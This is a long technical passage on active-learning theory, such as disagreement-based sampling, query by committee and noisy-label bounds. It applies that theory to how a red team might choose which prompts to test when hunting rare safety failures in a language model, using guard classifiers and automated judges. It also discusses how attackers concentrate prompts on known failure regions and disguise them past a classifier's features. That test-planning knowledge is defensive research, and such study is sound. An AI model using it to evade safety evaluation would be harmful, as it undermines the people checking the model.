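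For a cut-off on a line, θ is 2. Suppose the true boundary is at 50, prompts are spread evenly along the scale, and r is 3%. The ball then contains every cut-off between 47 and 53. These cut-offs disagree only on prompts between 47 and 53, which are 6% of all prompts, so the ratio is 6% divided by 3%, or 2. The ratio is the same for any small r because the region extends by r on each side of the boundary. A larger r can't raise it, because the region stops at the ends of the scale.

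A more realistic classifier turns each prompt into d numbers (features), takes a weighted sum of them and calls the prompt unsafe if the sum is positive. This classifier is called a linear separator, and its boundary is flat and passes through the origin. Hanneke reports that θ lies between (π/4)√d and π√d for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. With 400 features, θ is between about 16 and 63. Dasgupta gives the upper limit as √d, which is right only up to a constant factor.

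The square root comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. Two separators that disagree on a share r of inputs meet at an angle of πr, so the disagreement region is a band extending that angle on each side of the true boundary. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to any equator, so even a thin band contains a large share of the inputs.

Proofs that θ is small usually need fairly strict conditions. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) gives the first analysis of θ for decision trees, which classify an input with a series of yes-or-no questions about its features. The paper bounds θ by a power of the logarithm of the number of data points if no path through the tree uses the same feature twice and the data form a grid. It also proves that the label complexity can be much higher without these conditions. For some other rules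 θ has no upper limit, for example when the unsafe prompts can form an arbitrarily short interval.

### The bound for correct labels

When the class contains a classifier that makes no errors (the realizable case), the main result is that CAL reaches error ε with about

θ · d · log(1/ε) labels, compared with d/ε for random labelling.

Here ε is the share of inputs that the final classifier may get wrong, and θ is the disagreement coefficient. The letter d now stands for the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class is by the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible combination. The VC dimension is 1 for cut-offs on a line and equals the number of features for linear separators through the origin, so the two uses of d agree. The formula for CAL omits constants and some smaller logarithmic factors. The formula for random labelling is a lower bound on the number of labels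 needed. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) gives a number of random labels that is always enough for linear separators, which is larger than this lower bound by roughly a factor of log(1/ε).

Hanneke's proof follows the disagreement region as it shrinks. Suppose the region currently contains a share Δ of all inputs.

1. CAL obtains roughly θd labels at random inside the region.
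2. By a standard result on random labelling, every classifier that fits these labels is wrong on at most 1/(2θ) of the region.
3. Classifiers in V can be wrong only inside the region, so their error over all inputs is at most Δ/(2θ).
4. They are therefore all within distance Δ/(2θ) of the true rule. By the definition of θ, the inputs on which they disagree make up a share of at most θ × Δ/(2θ) = Δ/2.

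Each round of about θd labels thus halves the region. After log₂(1/ε) rounds, the region contains less than a fraction ε of the inputs, so no classifier left in V can have an error above ε. In the earlier example, with the boundary somewhere between 35 and 70, Δ is 35% and θ is 2. After one round, the remaining cut-offs are wrong on at most 8.75% of prompts and disagree on at most 17.5%.

If each of ten rounds of 300 tests halved the disagreement region, the region would end up about a thousand times smaller. But 300 labels are enough for a round only if θd is at most about 300. Even ignoring constants and logarithms, that limits a linear separator to somewhere between 20 and 50 features.

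With the constants included, the guarantee is much weaker. Hanneke's theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error after n labels is at most

2 · exp{ −n / [12θ(d ln(22θ) + ln(3n/δ))] }.

For a cut-off on a line, an error of one in a million and 95% confidence, the theorem's bound is about 5,800 labels, whereas CAL typically needs about 28. The theorem is useful for predicting how the number of labels grows as the target error falls, but not for estimating how many tests a team should plan.

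The growth rates alone suggest when the method is likely to save labels. The table assumes a linear separator with 400 features and θ = 50, and omits constants and the smaller logarithmic factors.

| Target error | Random labelling, d/ε | CAL, θd ln(1/ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40,000 | 92,000 |
| 0.1% | 400,000 | 138,000 |
| 0.01% | 4,000,000 | 184,000 |

CAL never requests more than one label per input, so it can't actually do worse than random labelling at an error of 1%, and the bound is uninformative there. The two formulas cross at an error of about 0.35%, and CAL's advantage grows quickly below that. A red team needs errors that low because, in the invented pool of a million prompts, a classifier that calls everything safe has an error of only 3.1%, and the optimistic classifier's error is 1.5%. But every figure in the table far exceeds a budget of 3,000 tests. A team with that budget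 would need a much simpler class of classifiers, or a problem much easier than the bound allows for.

Dasgupta saw a similar delay in a small experiment with ten features and two overlapping classes of data, where the best possible error was 5%. Active learning had no advantage until the error had fallen to about 8%. After 50 labels, it reached an error that random labelling would need about 500 labels to match. This result somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the algorithm used information about the best classifier that a real learner would not have.

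Papers on active learning often call the change from 1/ε to log(1/ε) an exponential improvement. Wiener and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, CAL achieves this kind of improvement if and only if θ grows no faster than a power of log(1/ε) as the target error falls. But the power can be very large. For linear separators on data from a mixture of k-dimensional Gaussians, their bound grows as the k-th power of log(1/ε). They also cite a result that, for some such data, the number of labels CAL requests among m inputs grows at least as fast as the (k − 1)/2-th power of log m. With 21 dimensions, this is the tenth power of log m, which, ignoring constants, is smaller than m only when m exceeds about three quadrillion. A team with a million prompts might therefore see no saving.

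All these savings depend on the data. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) summarises earlier work showing that, without limits on how the inputs are distributed, most classifier classes of interest have a worst case in which no active learner does much better than labelling randomly chosen inputs. A red team can't tell from the theory alone whether its own prompts are a favourable case.

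### Testing only part of the region

CAL treats every prompt in the disagreement region alike. If a thousand classifiers remain and 999 of them classify a prompt as safe, CAL requests its label just as it would if they split evenly. *Activized Learning* (2011) explains why researchers call such methods ["mellow"]: they never request a label they could infer, but they do not search for informative ones.

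Query by committee is more selective. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) analyses it with a committee of two. For each unlabelled input it draws, the learner picks a new pair of classifiers at random from the version space. It obtains the label only if the two disagree, then removes every classifier that gets the label wrong. It stops after a long enough run of agreements.

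If a share F of the version space calls a prompt safe, query by committee tests it with probability 2F(1 − F). That is 50% when the version space splits evenly and about 2% when it splits 99 to 1. Because it favours even splits, query by committee typically needs about 24 labels to shrink the version space a millionfold for a cut-off on a line, compared with 28 for CAL. The difference can be much larger in high dimensions. In one problem that Freund and colleagues study, the possible classifiers fill a ball, and each input corresponds to a plane through it. The label shows which side of the plane the true classifier is on. At the start every plane cuts the ball somewhere, so CAL would request every label. But in high dimensions most planes slice off only a sliver, and their labels provide almost no information. Query by committee tends to skip these, and each label it requests provides more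 than 0.672 bits on average, regardless of the number of dimensions.

When such a minimum exists, the number of labels grows roughly as d log(1/ε), without the factor θ. The proof assumes correct labels, a known prior (a probability for each classifier before any tests) and the ability to draw classifiers at random from the version space according to that prior. Sampling this way is hard with neural networks because, as Seung and colleagues point out, training usually gives single points in the version space and not a description of the whole space.

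Always choosing the most evenly split input can also fail. Freund and colleagues give an example with two separate cut-offs, which could stand for a target model with one boundary for English prompts and another for French ones. At every stage, the middle English prompt and the middle French prompt are equally informative. A learner that always chose the English one would keep halving the version space without ever learning the French boundary, so its error would stay high. Query by committee avoids this because it filters a random stream of inputs, in which French prompts keep arriving.

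Zhang and Chaudhuri (2014), in *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning*, achieve a similar saving without a prior. They use a predictor that can output "safe" or "unsafe" or abstain, and the learner requests labels only where it abstains. An optimisation procedure minimises abstentions, provided that the predictor's answers differ from those of any remaining classifier on at most a small share η of inputs. If η is zero, the predictor must abstain on the whole disagreement region, which gives CAL. They set η to 1/64 of the current round's target error. The predictor can then answer for prompts at the edge of the region, where a mistake would add little error, and the learner requests labels for the rest.

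Their bound is never worse than the one based on θ. For linear separators through the origin, on a broad family of distributions that includes the bell curve, it is lower by a factor of about √d · ln(1/ε). With 400 features and a target error of 0.1%, that is a factor of nearly 140, again ignoring constants. So a team that tests the disagreement region uniformly can waste most of its tests on prompts whose labels it could already guess with little risk.

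A pessimistic and an optimistic classifier can't help a team avoid this waste. They split one against one on every contested prompt, whether it is in the middle of the region or at the edge, so they behave like CAL. In the earlier example, the cut-offs at 35 and just below 70 disagree on everything in between, while two cut-offs picked at random, say 45 and 58, would disagree only on a stretch near the middle. A team could get closer to random picks by training a dozen failure predictors from different random starting points and testing the prompts that split them most evenly. These predictors would not be true random draws from the version space, so the theorem would not cover them, but they would still let the team rank the contested prompts.

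### Which assumptions a pair of guard models meets

Hanneke (2014), in *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, notes that active-learning methods have not helped in many applications, and in some have done worse than labelling randomly chosen examples. The bound for CAL assumes that the true rule is in the class, the learner tracks the whole version space, the inputs come from a fixed distribution, and every label is correct. A pair of neural guard models meets at most one of these four assumptions in any useful sense.

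**The true rule is in the class.** A large neural network can probably reproduce any pattern of passes and failures in a finite pool. If so, its VC dimension is at least the size of the pool, and the labels collected so far would never determine the label of an untested prompt. The disagreement region would then contain every untested prompt, and CAL would save no labels. A linear classifier on a few dozen features avoids this problem, but it is very unlikely to match the target model's behaviour exactly. CAL would then eventually remove the best available classifier from V, and its inferred labels would no longer be reliable. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) runs CAL on sets of classifiers that may not contain the best one, so the standard analysis does not apply there.

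**The learner tracks the whole version space.** Step 4 of CAL requires every remaining classifier to agree, but two classifiers can agree on a prompt that others in the version space would label differently. SG-networks come closest to meeting this requirement. Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes are much further from meeting it, because neither has to be consistent with the team's labels.

The version space also has to shrink as labels come in. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) describes a version of CAL that works in rounds and at least halves the disagreement region in each one. A team that runs a fixed pair of classifiers once doesn't get this repeated halving. In the invented pool, the disagreement region contains 6% of the prompts, so concentrating the tests there makes them about 17 times as dense as random tests would be. That gain is useful, but it stays constant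 as the target error falls. Both classifiers are also wrong on 2,920 prompts outside the region, so tests inside it cannot bring the error below 0.29%, however many the team runs.

**The inputs come from a fixed distribution.** A team can meet this assumption by drawing its prompts at random from a fixed pool, but the guarantee then covers only that pool. Small differences between the pool and real use do limited harm. Hanneke shows that if no set of inputs becomes more than twice as likely or less than half as likely, θ changes by at most a factor of four. Under the same condition, the final classifier's error can at most double. But if attackers invent a kind of prompt that the pool doesn't contain, neither limit applies, and the classifier could be wrong on all of those prompts.

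**CAL assumes every label is correct.** It permanently removes a classifier after a single mismatch, so one wrong label is enough to eliminate the true rule. Red-team labels are not that reliable, as the spread among Wan and colleagues' eight judges showed. Even with a perfect judge, the same problem arises if the target model answers a prompt safely on one try and unsafely on the next, because no rule that assigns each prompt a single label can fit both results.

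## Rare failures and the cost of finding the first one

Even if every label is correct, CAL saves no tests until the team has found a failure. The linear separators in the previous section make this easy to miss. Their boundary passes through the origin, so they classify exactly half of a uniform sphere as unsafe, and a team would find its first failure within a few tests. But a well-trained model may fail on only one prompt in 10,000.

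### The interval example

Dasgupta shows the effect of rarity with a class of classifiers that each label one interval of inputs positive. Suppose prompts again lie evenly along the 0-to-100 scale, but the target model fails only between two unknown points, and a share p of all prompts lies between them. The class contains every interval, so it includes the true rule.

The disagreement coefficient θ compares the size of the disagreement region with the distance r from the true rule. A classifier that marks only a tiny interval as unsafe, far from the real unsafe interval, misses every real failure, which is an error of p, and adds a few false alarms. Its distance from the true rule is barely above p, wherever the tiny interval lies. If r is slightly larger than p, the classifiers within distance r therefore disagree about every prompt on the scale, and θ is at least 1/p. For p = 1/10,000,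 θ is at least 10,000, compared with 2 for a single cut-off.

When r is smaller than p, a classifier within distance r must overlap the true interval, and each of its ends lies within r of the corresponding true end. These classifiers then disagree only in a strip of width 2r around each true end. The two strips have a total width of 4r, so the ratio is 4.

Learning therefore has a slow search phase and a fast refinement phase. During the search, every test passes, and a pass rules out only the intervals that contain the tested prompt. A short interval could still fit into any gap between tests, so CAL requests a label for every new prompt it draws, as random testing would. The search takes 1/p = 10,000 tests on average.

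Once a test fails, every remaining interval must contain that prompt, and the team can find each end by binary search. Even if the earlier tests had not narrowed down the ends, 21 tests for each would bring the error below one in a million. Refinement therefore takes at most 42 tests, after about 10,000 to find the first failure. Dasgupta's simulation of a noise-tolerant relative of CAL shows the same pattern. With an interval from 0.4 to 0.6 on a line from 0 to 1, the early queries were spread across the line and the later ones were concentrated at the interval's ends.

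The standard bound for CAL, θd log(1/ε), is too high here because it counts the search for the first failure again each time the error halves. With θ = 10,000, a VC dimension of 2 and a target error of one in a million, it gives about 276,000 labels. Dasgupta notes that some papers define θ by its limit as r shrinks to zero, which is 4 for intervals. With that value, the formula gives about 110 labels and leaves out the search altogether. Anyone who relies on a published θ should check which definition it uses.

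### What a disagreement region is worth

If a model fails each random test with probability p, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. For p = 1/10,000, a team needs about 30,000 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. With 3,000 tests, the chance is 26%.

Suppose the pessimistic and optimistic classifiers disagree on 6% of inputs, as in the invented pool, and the team tests only those. If p is the failure rate across the whole pool and these inputs contain a share c of all failures, their failure rate is cp/0.06. The proportion of testing saved in finding the first failure therefore depends entirely on c.

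| Share of failures inside the region | Failure rate inside it | Tests for a 95% chance of a find | Chance of a find in 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 600 | about 1,800 | 99% |
| Half | 1 in 1,200 | about 3,600 | 92% |
| 20% | 1 in 3,000 | about 9,000 | 63% |
| 6% | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 26% |
| None | 0 | no number is enough | 0% |

The rule beats random testing whenever the region where the classifiers disagree contains more than 6% of the failures, which is not a demanding condition. But the gain depends on information from outside the team's own tests. Before the first failure, the team's labels can't rule out a short unsafe interval anywhere, so a pair of classifiers built from those labels alone would disagree about every untested prompt. If a pair disagrees on only 6% of inputs, its agreement on the other 94% must come from another source, such as a guard model's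 training data, the failures of earlier models or an assumption about which prompts resemble each other. If that information is right, it can make the search up to 17 times shorter. If it is wrong and the region contains no failures, all 3,000 tests will pass, just as they would for a model that never fails.

### Better rules for choosing from the pool

A better rule than CAL can shorten the search in the interval example, but not by much. If tests are spaced 1/10,000 of the scale apart, 10,000 of them are certain to hit an interval of that length, while 30,000 random tests have only a 95% chance of hitting it.

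Hanneke and Yang prove that, in the worst case, no pool-based rule can do fundamentally better. Their proof uses the star number, which is the size of the largest set of inputs where, for some classifier in the class and each input in the set, another classifier in the class disagrees with the first on that input and agrees on the rest of the set. For intervals that cover at least a share w of the scale, the star number is about 2/w, or 20,000 here. The starting classifier calls everything safe, and for each of 20,000 evenly spaced prompts there is an interval that covers that prompt and misses the rest. A pass on one of these prompts therefore gives almost no information about the others. Up to a constant factor, every learner needs at least as many labels as the smaller of the star number and 1/ε, where ε is the error the team accepts. The bound includes 1/ε because a team that accepts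 an error above 1/10,000 can skip the search and call everything safe. That classifier would be useless to a red team because it misses every failure.

Verifying that a model is safe takes just as many tests. *Activized Learning* points out that learning a good classifier can take far fewer labels than confirming that it is good. If the target model never fails, a classifier that labels everything safe is correct before the first test, but ruling out a failure rate of 1/10,000 with 95% confidence still takes about 30,000 random tests without a failure.

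The search gets much shorter if the team knows more about the form of the failures. In *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data*, Black, Larsen and colleagues (2025) study rules that compare a single feature with a threshold, when the learner doesn't know which feature matters. Labeling all n inputs in a pool with d features then takes on the order of d + log n tests. For 400 features and a million prompts, that is about 420 tests, ignoring constants, however rare the failures are. If failures occur only at high values of one feature, the prompt with the highest value of that feature must be among them, so the team can start by testing the prompt with the highest value of each feature, at most 400 prompts in all. A failure that needs two features at once could escape this search. Black and colleagues show that when rules combine two thresholds, the learner must again test every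 prompt in the worst case.

### Writing prompts instead of drawing them

Red-teamers also write their own prompts, as do attack models trained to do so. Learning theorists call this a membership query, in which the learner makes up an input and asks for its label. A pool-based learner can request labels only for inputs that already exist.

Writing new prompts can take far fewer tests than drawing them from a fixed pool. Suppose each prompt has two features, the prompts in the pool all lie on a circle, and the model fails on everything beyond some straight line. A line can separate any one prompt on the circle from all the others, so in the worst case a team that draws from the pool has to test every prompt. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, prove that for straight boundaries in two dimensions, writing inputs reduces the number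 of labels needed from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

If the circle sits inside a square and the team can write a prompt for any point in the square, four tests at the corners are certain to find a failure, because a straight line that cuts off part of a square also cuts off at least one corner. The team can then use binary search along the sides to find where the line crosses them. If the line cuts off one in 10,000 of the prompts on the circle, the team needs fewer than 100 tests to locate it accurately.

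For intervals, however, Wang and Dughmi prove that writing inputs does not help, and the number of labels stays on the order of 1/ε. A prompt off the circle can show which way the boundary lies, but an interval's scale has no points outside it to test. Their results assume correct labels and a class that contains the true rule, and which classes benefit is still an open question. Wang and Dughmi also construct a class in which two well-chosen queries can confirm the correct labels on any set of inputs, but a learner that doesn't know the answer needs many more to find them. Jailbreaks often seem similar, since one that took weeks to find may take a single prompt to demonstrate.

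### How much of the search remains

The corner trick depends on unusual inputs following the same rule as ordinary ones. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) examines what happens when they might not. A halfspace is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and p is the probability that an input falls on the smaller side. The paper assumes that inputs follow a bell curve in d dimensions, but allows some labels to contradict the best halfspace.

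A learner that draws from a pool of m inputs provably needs at least about d/(p log m) labels, even when every label is correct. Finding the first failure takes about 1/p tests. In high dimensions, two random inputs are nearly at right angles, so the first failure gives almost no clue to where the next one is, and finding that one takes about another 1/p tests. The average of the failures points clearly towards the unsafe side only after roughly d of them have been found.

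A learner that can write inputs needs to do the search only once. Diakonikolas and colleagues give an algorithm that uses about min(1/p, 1/ε) labels for the search, plus d times a power of log(1/ε). With 400 dimensions, p = 1/10,000 and a pool of a million, the pool-based formula gives about 290,000 labels, while the search term for written inputs is 10,000. These figures show only how the number of labels grows, because the formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors that can be large at this scale. The algorithm also guarantees only that its final error is at most a constant multiple of the best halfspace's error, plus ε.

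The 1/p remains because of noise. With perfect labels, the learner could test points extremely far from the centre, where nearly half of all directions are unsafe. But real inputs almost never occur there, so every label at those points could be wrong with little effect on the overall error rate. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that with even a tiny amount of such noise, the learner must test ordinary inputs, where finding a failure takes about 1/p tests.

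Restricting the team to realistic inputs has a similar effect, even without noise. In *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (Hopkins, Kane and Lovett, 2019), the learner can write any input inside a ball, and the real inputs are spread evenly over that ball. A flat boundary can slice off a small cap anywhere, so the learner has to check each place where a cap could be. In d dimensions, the number of labels grows at least as fast as (1/ε) to the power (d − 1)/(d + 1). The exponent is 1/3 in two dimensions, 9/11 in ten and almost 1 in 400, so writing inputs hardly helps in high dimensions.

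A red team faces the same trade-off. Black and colleagues mention the old objection that a made-up input in a membership query may have no sensible label. This matters less for language models, because the target model responds to any text and a judge can label the response. But a failure on a bizarre prompt may reveal little about prompts people would really send, and a team that writes only realistic prompts loses much of what shortens the search.

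In theory, choosing inputs from a large enough pool can replace writing them. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* proves that, for halfspaces through the origin, a pool-based learner needs almost as few labels as one that writes its inputs, provided that the inputs cover every direction or its opposite and never concentrate on a flat surface through the origin. However, the number of unlabelled inputs in its construction grows exponentially with the dimension, even for a uniform distribution. If the number needed were 2ᵈ for d dimensions, a pool of a million prompts would be enough for only about 20 dimensions.

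### Starting from a known failure

The search term disappears if someone supplies the first failures. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that a few random examples from the rarer side, for instance from an existing dataset, can replace the search. A red team could take failures from incident reports or tests of an earlier model, although a collection of famous jailbreaks is not a random sample of failures.

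*Search Improves Label for Active Learning* models a person who searches for such examples. The learner presents its remaining classifiers, and the person either finds an input that all of them get wrong or reports that none exists. In the interval example, finding one failure this way reduces θ from at least 10,000 to at most 4. If the failures form k intervals, the algorithm uses at most about k + log₂(1/ε) searches to reach an error of ε. For five intervals and an error of one in a million, that is about 25 searches.

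In this count, each search is one step, even if it takes an expert a week. The model also assumes that a search will find a failure if one exists, which no red-teamer can guarantee.

Needing a separate example from each interval is probably realistic. Suppose a model has five unrelated kinds of failure, each with a probability of 1/10,000. Random testing needs about 6,000 tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, and about 46,000 for the same chance of finding all five. Refining the boundary around a known failure doesn't help find the others.

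### Attackers do not draw from the pool

The error in these theorems is a probability under one fixed distribution of inputs. Wang and Dughmi point out that a learner needs some access to that distribution, because otherwise an adversary could put all the probability on inputs the learner never tested. Someone attacking a deployed model does much the same thing when they write prompts they expect to make the model fail, and they can resend any that work.

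In the interval example, a classifier that calls everything safe is wrong on 0.01% of random prompts, but it is wrong on every prompt from an attacker who has found the interval and sends prompts only from there. The previous section's limit for small shifts in the inputs is useless here, because the attacker makes the unsafe interval 10,000 times as likely. Letting the red team write its own prompts doesn't solve this. A membership-query learner can test any input, but its guarantee still covers only inputs from the fixed distribution.

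The labels that CAL infers do not depend on the distribution, so if its other assumptions hold, they are correct whoever wrote the prompt. A team could then stop attackers by blocking the disagreement region along with everything known to be unsafe. Before finding the first failure, the team would have to block every untested prompt, but after the refinement phase it would block little more than the unsafe interval. The weak point is the assumption that the class contains the true rule. An attacker who invents a disguise that the team's features don't measure can make the model fail on a prompt that no classifier in the class can distinguish from a safe one.

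## What noisy judges and ambiguous policies do to the saving

Agnostic learning drops CAL's assumptions that every label is correct and that the class contains the true rule. Let ν be the error of the best classifier in the class, measured against the judges' labels. The learner aims for an error of at most ν + ε, so ε is now the excess over the best classifier's error. For a red team, ν arises because judges make mistakes, the target model answers the same prompt differently on different tries, and the classifier's features may miss something that makes the model fail.

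### An algorithm that tolerates wrong labels

Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni (2007), in *A general agnostic active learning algorithm*, adapted CAL to this setting. Their algorithm, DHM, keeps one list of prompts whose labels it requested and another of prompts whose labels it inferred. For each new prompt, it takes these steps:

1. Find the best-fitting classifier that calls the prompt safe and the best-fitting one that calls it unsafe. Both must agree with every inferred label, and then contradict as few requested labels as possible.
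2. Compare the two classifiers' error rates on all the prompts so far.
3. If one is worse by more than a margin Δ, infer the other one's label. Otherwise, request the label.

Suppose that after 1,000 prompts, the best classifier that classifies the new prompt as safe contradicts 80 labels, and the best one that classifies it as unsafe contradicts 83. A difference of three could easily be due to chance, so DHM requests the label. CAL would have eliminated every classifier by then, because each one has contradicted at least one label.

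DHM treats inferred labels as fixed but lets the learner overrule requested ones, which come from a judge who may be wrong. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the best classifier in the class agrees with every inferred label. But if that classifier misses some kind of failure, DHM may wrongly infer "safe" for prompts of that kind and never test them.

DHM has to refit the pessimistic and optimistic classifiers in step 1 for every prompt. A team could do this with a small classifier, but it would be impractical with a guard model. The proof also requires the exact minimum number of contradictions, which is intractable to compute for linear separators in high dimensions.

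The margin Δ shrinks slowly as prompts accumulate. With a single cut-off in the middle of the scale, perfect labels and 95% confidence, DHM would request labels for roughly the first 680 prompts under the formula that Dasgupta and colleagues suggest. Dasgupta names loose margins as one of the two main obstacles to using DHM on real data, because they make the learner test far too many points.

### What noise costs

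For a class with VC dimension d and disagreement coefficient θ, Dasgupta gives the number of labels DHM needs as about

θ · (d log²(1/ε) + dν²/ε²).

Random labelling needs at least about d/ε + dν/ε² labels. No active learner can avoid the noise term altogether, because every class has some distribution on which any learner needs at least about dν²/ε² labels. The table assumes 20 features, θ = 10 and ε = 0.1%, and leaves out constants.

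| Best achievable error, ν | Random labelling | DHM | Lower bound for any learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 22,000 | 9,500 | less than 1 |
| 1% | 220,000 | 29,500 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 1,020,000 | 510,000 | 50,000 |

In the first row, ν is a tenth of ε, and the noise term adds about two labels to DHM's total. Halving ε would raise that total only to about 11,600. In the second row, ν is ten times ε, and noise accounts for two thirds of the total. Halving ε would triple that total to about 92,000. When noise dominates, random labelling needs about 1/(θν) times as many labels as DHM. This ratio is 10 in the second row and 2 in the third, and DHM would save nothing if ν were 10%.

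The noise term comes from the difficulty of telling a slightly biased coin from a fair one. Suppose 10% of prompts belong to a kind that judges label unsafe 52% of the time. A classifier that calls them all unsafe is wrong on 4.8% of the whole pool, and one that calls them all safe is wrong on 5.2%. A team would need about 1,700 labels of this kind of prompt to be 95% sure which classifier is better, and choosing the better one would reduce error by only 0.4 percentage points. If the bias were half as large, with judges labeling these prompts unsafe 51% of the time, the team would need four times as many labels. Testing prompts at random would multiply the number of labels needed by ten, because only one prompt in ten would be of this kind.

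### An improvement for every class

The leading term of DHM's bound includes θ, and earlier general bounds used θ or something similar, so for some classes these bounds guaranteed no improvement over random labelling. Hanneke (2025) proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* that the leading term doesn't need θ. The best possible label complexity always has a smaller leading term than random labelling, by a factor proportional to ν. In the table's second row, that would reduce the leading term to the order of the 2,000 labels in the last column.

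A limit on how often two classifiers can disagree helps explain the factor ν. When they disagree on a prompt, one of them must contradict the prompt's label, so two classifiers with error rates close to ν can disagree on at most about 2ν of all inputs. On the remaining inputs they make the same mistakes, so labels there can't help determine which is better.

In the invented pool, the two classifiers disagree on 6% of prompts, and their error rates differ by 3.6 percentage points. To estimate that difference with a standard error of 0.1 points, a team needs about 2,300 labels from the disagreement region or about 59,000 from the whole pool. This saving is probably the best theoretical argument for the proposed rule, but it applies only to finding which of two given classifiers has the lower error rate, and both may be poor.

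Hanneke's algorithm has to handle a whole class of classifiers, not just one pair. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes its strategy as isolating "variance regions" and uses a similar one to learn from random labels. The paper's method looks for two classifiers that both have nearly the lowest error but disagree on an unusually large share of inputs. If the labels on those inputs were clean, one of the two classifiers would have a visibly higher error, so the labels must be noisy. The method sets that region aside and repeats the search until it finds no more such pairs. It then returns a classifier that meets a separate error limit in each region. An active learner could also test the noisy regions more densely than the rest, which is presumably how the saving arises.

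The title's "always" refers to the leading term, which dominates as ε shrinks while ν stays fixed. At error levels within a red team's labeling budget, other terms may be larger. Problems with noise of up to ν include noiseless ones, so these other terms must at least cover the number of labels needed without noise. Wang and Dughmi show that in pool-based learning this number grows as log(1/ε) if the star number is finite, and otherwise at least as fast as 1/ε. Intervals of any length have an infinite star number. For intervals with ν at 1%, the leading term, dν²/ε², exceeds 1/ε only when ε is below 0.02%. Hanneke's result therefore does not remove the long search for a first failure.

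Noise also means that fewer classes allow savings. Hanneke and Yang show that, without noise, active learning clearly improves on random labelling if the class's star number is much smaller than d/ε. If each label may be wrong with probability up to β, the star number has to be much smaller than (1 − 2β)d/ε, which is a fifth of the noise-free limit when β is 40%.

Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, take a different approach because disagreement-based methods are inefficient on some inputs. Their algorithm needs at most about log|H| times as many labels as the best possible algorithm, where |H| is the number of classifiers in the class. For a million classifiers, that factor is about 14 before constants. They also show that doing better in general is NP-hard. But they guarantee only an error within a constant multiple of the best, which could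 be useless to a red team. If ν is 2% and the constant is 2, the guarantee allows an error of 4%, which is worse than the 3.1% error of a classifier that calls everything in the invented pool safe.

### Noise at the boundary

How much noise hurts depends on where it occurs. Dasgupta and colleagues tested this with a single cut-off at the middle of a line and 10,000 random points, repeating each experiment 20 times. In one version, every label had the same chance of being wrong, either 10% or 20%. In the other, the overall error was the same but the wrong labels lay near the boundary. With 10% noise in this second version, a prompt at 50 on the 0-to-100 scale was labelled unsafe half the time, one at 60 was labelled unsafe 75% of the time, and labels below 30 or above 70 were always right.

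DHM requested exponentially fewer labels than the number of points it saw when the errors were spread evenly, but the saving was only polynomial when they were near the boundary. Dasgupta explains that the disagreement region gets noisier as it shrinks, so a learner that concentrates its tests there moves towards the least reliable labels.

Suppose a team wants an excess error of 0.1%. With evenly spread noise of 10%, its cut-off has to be within about an eighth of a point of the true one. Binary search can find such a cut-off in nine steps. If the team labels seven neighbouring prompts at each step and takes the majority, it needs 63 labels and has about a 97% chance of getting every step right. Halving the excess error takes one more step, which means seven more labels.

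With boundary noise, the cut-off can be as much as two points off, because mistakes on near coin flips add little error. But the team still needs more labels, because at 52 the labels are unsafe only 55% of the time. Finding out which side of the boundary that point is on takes about 270 labels for 95% confidence, and halving the excess error doubles that number.

Whether those mistakes matter to a red team depends on the source of the noise. If careful judges split evenly over one response, either label is defensible, but if the target model produces a clearly harmful response on half of its tries, the prompt is a serious failure. The mathematics does not distinguish the two cases, because each prompt is labeled unsafe half the time and calling it safe adds no excess error.

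A team can avoid this confusion by changing what the label means, for example by counting a prompt as unsafe if at least one of five responses is harmful. A prompt that fails half the time then gets an unsafe label 97% of the time. But labels are now noisy for prompts that fail less often, since one that fails 10% of the time gets an unsafe label 41% of the time. This method also takes up to five responses per prompt.

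Broadwater and Broadwater's measurements suggest that many prompts are of this uncertain kind. When they sampled 150 responses per prompt instead of five, 783 more prompts had at least one failure, about 14% of the benchmark. If each of those prompts failed on 3% of tries, a classifier that called them safe would be wrong on 0.4% of all single-response labels. Those errors alone would exceed the table's target error of 0.1%.

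### How much judges disagree

Wan and colleagues' eight automated judges show how large the judges' share of ν could be. If the human annotator was right about the 48 successes among the 1,040 responses, the strictest judge, which counted about 20, missed at least 28, an error rate of at least 2.7%. By the same count, the most lenient judge, which reported about 80, was wrong about at least 32 of them, an error rate of at least 3.1%. A judge that labelled every attack a failure would have had an error rate of 4.6%.

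With ν at 3%, 20 features and 3,000 tests, the lower bound on excess error is about 0.25%, ignoring constants. In a pool of a million prompts, that is about 2,500 mistakes on top of the roughly 30,000 that come from ν.

The judges' disagreements were concentrated, as in the boundary-noise experiment. The human counted 35% of the responses that split the judges as successful attacks. When all eight judges agreed, the human contradicted them in at most about 2% of cases. If a team knew only that a response had split the judges, its best guess would be "failed attack", and it would be wrong about a third of the time.

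Adding judges helps only if their mistakes are independent. If five judges are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. But automated judges may well make the same mistakes, and a vote can't correct a mistake they all make. The human labels are also uncertain because they come from a single annotator. Another person could easily have reached a different count on the responses that divided the automated judges.

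Judge error also affects which tests are worth running. Suppose a judge catches every real failure but also flags 3% of safe responses. In the invented pool, 3,000 tests would then produce the following reports:

| Where the 3,000 tests go | Real failures reported | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers say safe | 3 | 90 |
| The classifiers disagree | 600 | 72 |
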